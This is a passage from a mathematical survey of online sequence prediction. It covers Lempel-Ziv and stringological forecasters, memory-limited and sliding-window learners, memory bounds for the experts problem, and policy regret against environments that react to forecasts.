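Still, the comparison understates the older forecaster's guarantee, because $n/\sqrt{\log n}$ is its bound for arbitrary sequences. Its regret bound for a sequence with $c$ phrases is roughly $\sqrt{cn}+kc/2$. The Thue–Morse sequence has so few different strings of each length that $c$ is at most of order $n^{2/3}$. The best order-$k$ rule makes at most $n/k$ errors. Adding these to the regret and choosing $k$ of order $n^{1/6}$ bounds the forecaster's total number of errors by order $n^{5/6}$, which is much smaller than $n/\sqrt{\log n}$ but still much larger than $\log^2n$.

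The new bound is also weak for the list of all binary words, which is simple because it counts upwards rather than because it repeats. A string that occurs for the first time cannot lie within a copied phrase, so it must cross a boundary between phrases, and only $\ell-1$ strings of length $\ell$ can cross any one boundary. Since the list soon contains all $2^\ell$ strings of length $\ell$, it has at least of order $n/\log^2n$ phrases. The mistake bound is then at least of order $n/\log n$, although Leshem's forecaster makes only $O(\sqrt n)$ errors on this sequence.

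### Interleaved sequences and faster algorithms

The later papers aim for richer measures and better running times. *Stringological sequence prediction II* (Kosoy, July 2026) treats automata that read the least significant digit first, for which the bound becomes $O(ba\log(ba)\log n)$. It also introduces arithmetic repetition complexity, the size of the smallest system of equations that determines the sequence. Each equation either fixes a single outcome or sets the outcomes at evenly spaced positions equal to those at earlier evenly spaced positions.

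Thue–Morse needs only five equations, whatever its length. With outcomes numbered from 0, they are $y_0=0$, $y_1=1$ and, for all later positions,

$$y_{2t}=y_t,\qquad y_{4t+1}=y_{2t+1},\qquad y_{4t+3}=y_t .$$

For a system of size $c$, a polynomial-time forecaster makes $O(c\log n)$ mistakes, which lowers the bound on the Thue–Morse sequence from order $\log^2n$ to order $\log n$. However, Kosoy found no useful bound on this forecaster's memory.

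*Stringological sequence prediction III* (Kosoy, September 2026) uses a less expressive complexity measure to reduce memory. Its programs build a string by interleaving others, taking one outcome from each in turn. The Thue–Morse sequence, for example, is itself interleaved with a copy of itself with 0s and 1s swapped. Each program's rules are arranged in layers, where all rules in a layer interleave the same number of strings, and the complexity is the largest number of rules in any layer. Both the number of mistakes and the memory are nearly proportional to the complexity, apart from logarithmic factors in $n$, but the memory grows exponentially with the number of different rule lengths allowed. It is not known whether saving memory requires giving up expressiveness.

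*Efficient Lempel-Ziv Prediction with the Run-Length BWT* (November 2026) speeds up LZ77 voting. For a fixed alphabet, the original implementation takes $O(z\log^7n)$ time per round because it rebuilds an index of the past each time. The new one keeps the reversed past in a compressed, sorted form that places all occurrences of the current phrase next to each other, so it can count their votes directly. An update takes $O(\log z+\log\log n)$ time but uses somewhat more memory. A variant predicts the outcome with more than half the votes if there is one, and can predict anything otherwise. The mistake bound is still $z(1+\log_2n)$, because its proof only uses the cases with a majority.

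### Noise

The mistake bounds are strongest when the sequence has no noise. A single random error usually ends the current phrase, and over 10,000 rounds each new phrase adds at most 14 mistakes to the bound. Fair coin flips produce about $n/\log_2n$ phrases, so the bound is about $n$ and guarantees nothing. On the order-3 chain in which the likelier outcome has probability 0.7, the bound is about $0.88n$ mistakes, while the ramp makes close to $0.3n$.

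The voting forecaster also has no regret guarantee, because it is deterministic. But exponential weights can combine it with a ramp for some window length. The expected number of errors then exceeds that of the better of the two by at most $0.589\sqrt n$, or 59 in 10,000 rounds. On Thue–Morse this guarantees at most 430 expected errors instead of 371, and on every sequence the regret against order-$k$ rules is at most 59 more than the ramp's.

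## The forecaster's own memory and outcomes that react to forecasts

In the guarantees against order-$k$ rules, only the comparison strategies have limited memory. The ramp that competes with them keeps counts for every context from the first round on. It can therefore announce different probabilities after two pasts that end in the same $k$ outcomes, so it is not an order-$k$ rule. No order-$k$ rule could achieve the same guarantee. If every outcome is the one to which the rule assigns the lower probability in the current context, the rule loses at least $n/2$, while another order-$k$ rule predicts every outcome correctly.

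Limiting the forecaster's own memory is a separate restriction that also affects regret. The environment can have memory too, if earlier forecasts influence later outcomes. An individual sequence has no such memory, because forecasts cannot change a fixed string.

### Forecasters with few states

In *Finite-memory universal prediction of individual sequences*, Meron and Feder (2004) study forecasters that are themselves machines with $S$ states. For deterministic state changes and absolute loss, they find that the best achievable regret per round against constant predictions is $1/(2S)$ on long sequences, so it does not shrink to zero when the number of states is fixed.

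A counter with states 0 to $S-1$ achieves this rate. An outcome of 1 moves it up one state, unless it is already at $S-1$, and an outcome of 0 moves it down one, unless it is already at 0. In state $i$ the forecaster announces $(i+\frac12)/S$.

To bound the regret, pair each step up with a step down between the same two states. Such a pair contains one 1 and one 0. The forecaster loses $1+1/S$ on it and every constant loses exactly 1, so the excess is $1/(2S)$ per round. When the counter is stuck at an end, the forecaster loses only $1/(2S)$. A few steps remain unpaired because the counter may finish in a different state from the one it started in. If $S$ is odd and the counter starts in the middle, they add at most $S/8$, and the regret on every sequence is at most

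$$\frac{n}{2S}+\frac S8 .$$

For 10,000 rounds and 201 states, this bound is 50 errors, the same as the ramp's with an unlimited counter. The state fits into eight bits. To compete with the order-3 rules, the forecaster can keep a separate 71-state counter of this kind for each context. These counters and the last three outcomes take 59 bits in total, and the bound is 141 errors, again the same as the ramp's.

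Log loss and square loss allow lower regret than absolute loss when memory is unlimited, but higher regret when the forecaster has few states. For deterministic machines with $S$ states, Meron and Feder prove that the best regret per round under log loss and square loss lies between the orders $S^{-4/5}$ and $S^{-2/3}$, both larger than $1/S$. A likely reason is that absolute loss only requires the forecaster to know which outcome is more frequent, whereas log loss and square loss also require it to settle near the right probability. Random state changes reduce the regret to order $1/S$ for square loss and to at most order $(\log S)/S$ for log loss.

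*Prediction of Individual Sequences using Universal Deterministic Finite State Machines* (Ingber and Feder, 2006) later improved the lower bound for log loss. For sequences of real numbers under square loss, *Finite-memory prediction as well as the empirical mean* (2014) shows that the best possible rate is $S^{-2/3}$. A machine whose memory of old outcomes decays exponentially achieves this rate.

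### Forecasters that see only the last M outcomes

A window uses memory much less efficiently than a counter. Suppose a forecaster sees the last 100 outcomes and predicts the more common one, and the sequence alternates between runs of 60 ones and runs of 60 zeros.

At the end of a run of zeros, the window contains 60 zeros and 40 ones. The next 40 outcomes are all ones, but they replace the 40 old ones, so the zeros keep their majority. Zeros begin to drop out only after that. The forecaster therefore predicts 0 for the first 50 rounds of the new run, when every outcome is a 1, and makes the opposite error when the zeros return. It errs in 84% of rounds, compared with 50% for always predicting 0 or always predicting 1. Smoothing doesn't help here, because a lead of 20 is clear evidence. Exponential weights with $\eta$ tuned to 100 rounds also errs 84% of the time.

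Schneider and Vodrahalli (2024), in *Online Learning with Bounded Recall*, prove that this failure is general. For any method that puts almost all its weight on whichever action did clearly better in the window, there is a sequence on which regret stays above a fixed fraction of the number of rounds. *Adversarial Online Learning with Temporal Feedback Graphs* (2024) points out that this can happen with any learning rate, even if the window covers a tenth of the game.

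A simple fix is to discard more data by restarting an ordinary algorithm every $M$ rounds. The forecaster then never uses more than the last $M$ outcomes, and its regret in each block is small. With the ramp, the regret is at most $\frac12\sqrt M$ per block, or 5% of the rounds for $M=100$. Schneider and Vodrahalli show that no forecaster with this window can guarantee regret of smaller order than $\sqrt{(\ln N)/M}$ per round against $N$ actions. Even for two actions, $M$ outcomes are too few to distinguish reliably between a fair coin and one with a bias of about $1/\sqrt M$.

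Restarting requires a clock, and the forecasts get worse after every restart. Schneider and Vodrahalli instead run the algorithm from each possible starting point in the window and average the $M$ forecasts. The result is the same as averaging $M$ restarting forecasters whose restarts fall in different rounds. Each of these forecasters has low regret, so under a linear loss their average does too. Recent outcomes get more weight because more of the runs include them.

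Some such dependence on order is necessary. Consider a forecaster without a clock that only counts the ones among its last 100 outcomes, and let $\varepsilon$ be its worst regret per round on long sequences. If a sequence repeats every 100 rounds and has 60 ones per period, the window always contains 60 ones, so the forecaster always announces the same $p$. Its regret per round is $0.2(1-p)$, so $p$ must be at least $1-5\varepsilon$. By the same argument, it must favour 0 just as strongly when the window contains 60 zeros. It therefore behaves almost like the majority rule on the alternating runs, and its errors there imply $\varepsilon\ge7.7\%$. Longer windows give almost exactly the same lower bound if the runs lengthen in proportion.

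Schneider and Vodrahalli mention several settings with a limit of this kind, including firms that must delete old data and language models that read streams longer than their context window. A forecaster that may choose what to remember should not store a window of recent outcomes. Eight bits can hold the last eight outcomes or the state of a 256-state counter. The counter's regret on long sequences is 0.2% of the rounds, while a ramp restarted every eight rounds guarantees only that regret is at most 18%.

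### Too many strategies to store

The forecaster needs only a counter for the constant strategies because it can compute their losses from the outcomes. In the general experts problem, the $N$ strategies can be anything, such as $N$ people's opinions, and the forecaster learns each loss only when it arrives. Exponential weights then needs $N$ running totals.

Srinivas, Woodruff and colleagues (2022), in *Memory Bounds for the Experts Problem*, proved the first bounds for forecasters with less storage. With storage $B$, the regret is at least of order

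$$\sqrt{\frac{Nn}{B}},$$

even if the rounds are independent draws from one distribution. They also gave a forecaster that matches this, up to logarithmic factors, when the rounds arrive in random order. For a million strategies, 100 million rounds and room for 10,000 numbers, the formula gives 100,000 extra errors, or 0.1% of the rounds, apart from constants and logarithms. Exponential weights with full storage guarantees about 26,000.

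*Online Prediction in Sub-linear Space* (Peng and Zhang, 2022) gave the first forecaster with vanishing regret per round and storage well below $N$ for arbitrary fixed sequences. The forecaster runs exponential weights on a small pool of strategies. At regular intervals, it adds a few random strategies to the pool. It removes a strategy if an older member has done nearly as well since the newer one joined.

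The best strategy overall, $f^*$, may never enter the pool, but the regret is still small. If $f^*$ were added at the start of an interval, an older member might eventually push it out. In that case, the older member does nearly as well as $f^*$ until that time, so the forecaster can rely on it instead. If no member would push $f^*$ out, the forecaster may do badly in that interval, but it also has at least a $1/N$ chance of drawing $f^*$ and keeping it for good. There are therefore only about $N$ such intervals before that happens. Achieving low regret takes less memory than identifying even an approximately best strategy, which requires storage of order $N$.

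Aamand, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Space Bounds for Learning with Experts*, improved the rate by running pools over intervals of several lengths. Peng and Rubinstein (2023), in *Near Optimal Memory-Regret Tradeoff for Online Learning*, then matched the lower bound of Srinivas and colleagues. Peng and Rubinstein's basic removal rule keeps a strategy only if it beats an imaginary competitor that switches to the best pool member in every interval. Only about $\log n$ strategies pass this test.

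These results assume that the losses do not depend on the forecaster's choices. Peng and Rubinstein also consider an adversary that sees which strategies the forecaster has followed so far. Against this adversary, storage of order $\sqrt N$ is necessary and sufficient for vanishing regret per round, up to logarithmic factors. If the adversary also sees the forecaster's current probabilities, the requirement rises to order $N$.

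*Online Learning with Limited Information in the Sliding Window Model* (Braverman, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a forecaster limited in both what it sees and what it stores. In each round, the forecaster learns only the loss of the strategy it followed and of one other. This is enough for low regret over every interval of rounds, including the most recent $W$, with storage that grows only polylogarithmically. Without the second loss, the forecaster cannot achieve low regret over every interval, however much memory it has, although its regret over the whole game can still grow more slowly than $n$.

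| Forecaster | Storage | Regret, apart from logarithmic factors |
|---|---|---|
| Srinivas and colleagues, random order | $B$ | $\sqrt{Nn/B}$ |
| Peng and Zhang | $N^\delta$ | $N^2n^{2/(2+\delta)}$ |
| Aamand and colleagues | $N^\delta$ | $N^2n^{1/(1+\delta)}$ |
| Peng and Rubinstein, fixed losses | $B$ | $\sqrt{Nn/B}$ |
| Peng and Rubinstein, adversary sees past choices | $B$ | larger of $\sqrt{Nn/B}$ and $\sqrt N\,n/B$ |
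| Braverman and colleagues, two losses per round | polylogarithmic | $\sqrt{Nn}$ |
| Braverman and colleagues, one loss per round | polylogarithmic | $Nn^{2/3}$ |

The lower bounds are for arbitrary strategies and imply little about structured classes such as the order-$k$ rules, for which one counter per context is enough. Peng and Rubinstein leave the trade-off for structured classes to future work.

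### When forecasts change the outcomes

A forecast can influence what happens next. Suppose an agency announces each day the probability of a petrol shortage. If it announced any risk the day before, nervous drivers fill their tanks, causing a shortage on every even-numbered day. If it announced 0, nobody hoards and there is no shortage. There is also no shortage on the first day.

If the agency uses the ramp with the width suited to 10,000 days, its forecast starts at 0.5 and never gets near 0, so the outcomes are 010101…. It announces 0.5 on odd days and 0.495 on even days, for a total loss of 5,025. On the same outcomes, "always 0" and "always 1" each lose 5,000, so the agency's regret is only 25. But if it had always announced 0, there would have been no shortages and it would have lost nothing.

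The regret bound is correct, but its benchmark replays "always 0" on outcomes that "always 0" would have prevented. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, propose a different measure. Let $\ell_t(p_1,\dots,p_t)$ be the loss in round $t$, which may now depend on all forecasts so far. Ordinary regret against the constants is

$$\sum_{t=1}^n\ell_t(p_1,\dots,p_t)-\min_q\sum_{t=1}^n\ell_t(p_1,\dots,p_{t-1},q),$$

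while policy regret is

$$\sum_{t=1}^n\ell_t(p_1,\dots,p_t)-\min_q\sum_{t=1}^n\ell_t(q,\dots,q).$$

The agency's policy regret is 5,025, and it grows in proportion to the number of days. The two definitions of regret agree when the sequence of outcomes is fixed. If the forecaster randomizes, both use its expected loss.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari also point out that an algorithm can achieve low ordinary regret by raising the losses of the alternatives it is compared with. If an action causes a loss of 1 in the next round no matter what the player does then, repeating it forever keeps the ordinary regret bounded.

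Policy regret is harder to define against strategies that react to outcomes, such as order-$k$ rules, because each rule would have to be evaluated on the outcomes it would have caused. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (2026) extends the definition to strategies that react to the history of play, and restricts memory by requiring players to behave similarly after similar histories.

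### Environments that never forget

No forecaster can guarantee low policy regret against an environment with unlimited memory. In Arora, Dekel and Tewari's proof, the forecaster's first action determines its loss in every later round. Let $y$ be the action it is most likely to take first. If it starts with $y$, it loses 1 in every later round, and otherwise it loses nothing. With two actions, $y$ has probability at least $1/2$, so the forecaster's expected loss over $n$ rounds is at least $(n-1)/2$. It would have lost nothing by playing the other action throughout. Its ordinary regret is still zero, because its later actions don't affect its loss.

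The same idea works for predicting bits. Suppose all later outcomes are fair coin flips if the first prediction is $y$, and all equal $1-y$ otherwise. The expected policy regret is then at least about $n/4$. Learning doesn't help, because only the first prediction matters and the forecaster makes it before seeing any outcomes.

### Environments that remember a few forecasts

If the loss depends only on the current action and the last $r$ before it, policy regret per round can vanish. Arora, Dekel and Tewari's method holds each action for a batch of $\tau$ rounds and gives the average loss of the batch to an ordinary algorithm as if it were a single round. Only the first $r$ rounds of a batch still reflect the previous action. If the ordinary algorithm has a regret of at most $R(J)$ over $J$ rounds, the policy regret is at most

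$$\tau R\!\left(\frac n\tau\right)+\frac{rn}\tau+\tau .$$

When $R(J)$ is of order $\sqrt J$, batches of about $n^{1/3}$ rounds give a policy regret of order $n^{2/3}$. In the petrol example, the agency would learn from a batch of zero forecasts that shortages stop after it announces no risk.

The method works even with bandit feedback, where the player sees only the loss of the action it took. With two actions, a memory of one and a million rounds, the bound for a standard bandit algorithm is about 42,700, or 4.3% of the rounds. The same algorithm's ordinary regret is at most about 3,100.

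*Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) shows that the exponent $2/3$ is often unavoidable. One of its cases is a switching cost, an extra loss of 1 whenever the player changes its action, which is a simple example of an environment with a memory of one. The table shows how the policy regret grows, ignoring logarithmic factors.

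| Environment | Player sees the loss of every current action | Player sees only its own loss |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | $\sqrt n$ | $\sqrt n$ |
| Switching cost | $\sqrt n$ | $n^{2/3}$ |
| Remembers one earlier action | between $\sqrt n$ and $n^{2/3}$ | $n^{2/3}$ |
| Remembers a fixed number, two or more | $n^{2/3}$ | $n^{2/3}$ |
| Remembers everything | $n$ | $n$ |

In the construction for switching costs with bandit feedback, the losses of both actions follow the same random walk, with one always higher by $n^{-1/3}$. A player that stays with one action sees only a random walk and learns nothing about which action is better. Each switch gives one noisy comparison, and detecting such a small gap takes about $n^{2/3}$ comparisons. A player that switches that often incurs a switching cost of about $n^{2/3}$, while one that doesn't loses about $n^{-1/3}$ per round because it doesn't know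 which action is better.

An earlier proof needed losses that could drift without limit. *Bandits with Switching Costs* (2013) removed this requirement, and *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (November 2026) sharpens the rate to $(n/\log n)^{2/3}$. *Bandits with Feedback Graphs and Switching Costs* (2019) gives a rate of $K^{1/3}n^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors, for $K$ actions and a fixed memory.

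The rate can be $n^{2/3}$ even when the player sees the loss of every action, because it sees only what each action would have lost after the actual past, not after a different one. *Online Convex Optimization Against Adversaries with Memory and Application to Statistical Arbitrage* (2013) studies players who also see the losses after other pasts. If the losses are also convex and change only gradually with each past decision, the policy regret is of order $\sqrt n$, by a theorem that *Online Control with Adversarial Disturbances* (2019) uses for control problems.

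### Conflicts between the two kinds of regret

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) proves that low policy regret can rule out low standard regret, and vice versa, so policy regret is not simply the stricter standard. Its example has two actions and an environment with a memory of two. If the player's last two actions were the same, it receives a reward of 1 for switching and a smaller reward $c$ for staying. If they differed, it receives nothing.

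Take $c=0.6$. Each switch earns 1 but is followed by a round that earns nothing, so it is best to stay with one action forever, which gives zero policy regret. The replay, however, credits the other action with 1 in every round, so the ordinary regret is $0.4n$. A player that switches rarely and divides its time equally between the actions still has an ordinary regret of about $0.2n$, and one that switches often has linear policy regret. (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues use $c=0.5$ in their outline of the proof. With that value, the pattern 00110011… has no regret of either kind, but any $c$ strictly between 0.5 and 1 produces the conflict.)

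They argue that an opponent with its own interests is unlikely to behave like this. If both players in a game use algorithms that have low ordinary regret and are stable, meaning that their choices change little when a few past actions change, then both also have low policy regret. Exponential weights is stable.

*Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) starts from a similar condition but limits the size of the environment's reaction instead of the length of its memory. The losses may depend on every past action, provided that the total effect of this history on them is at most of order $\sqrt n$. A switching cost can violate this condition even though it depends only on the current and previous actions, because a single change of action can make the loss jump.
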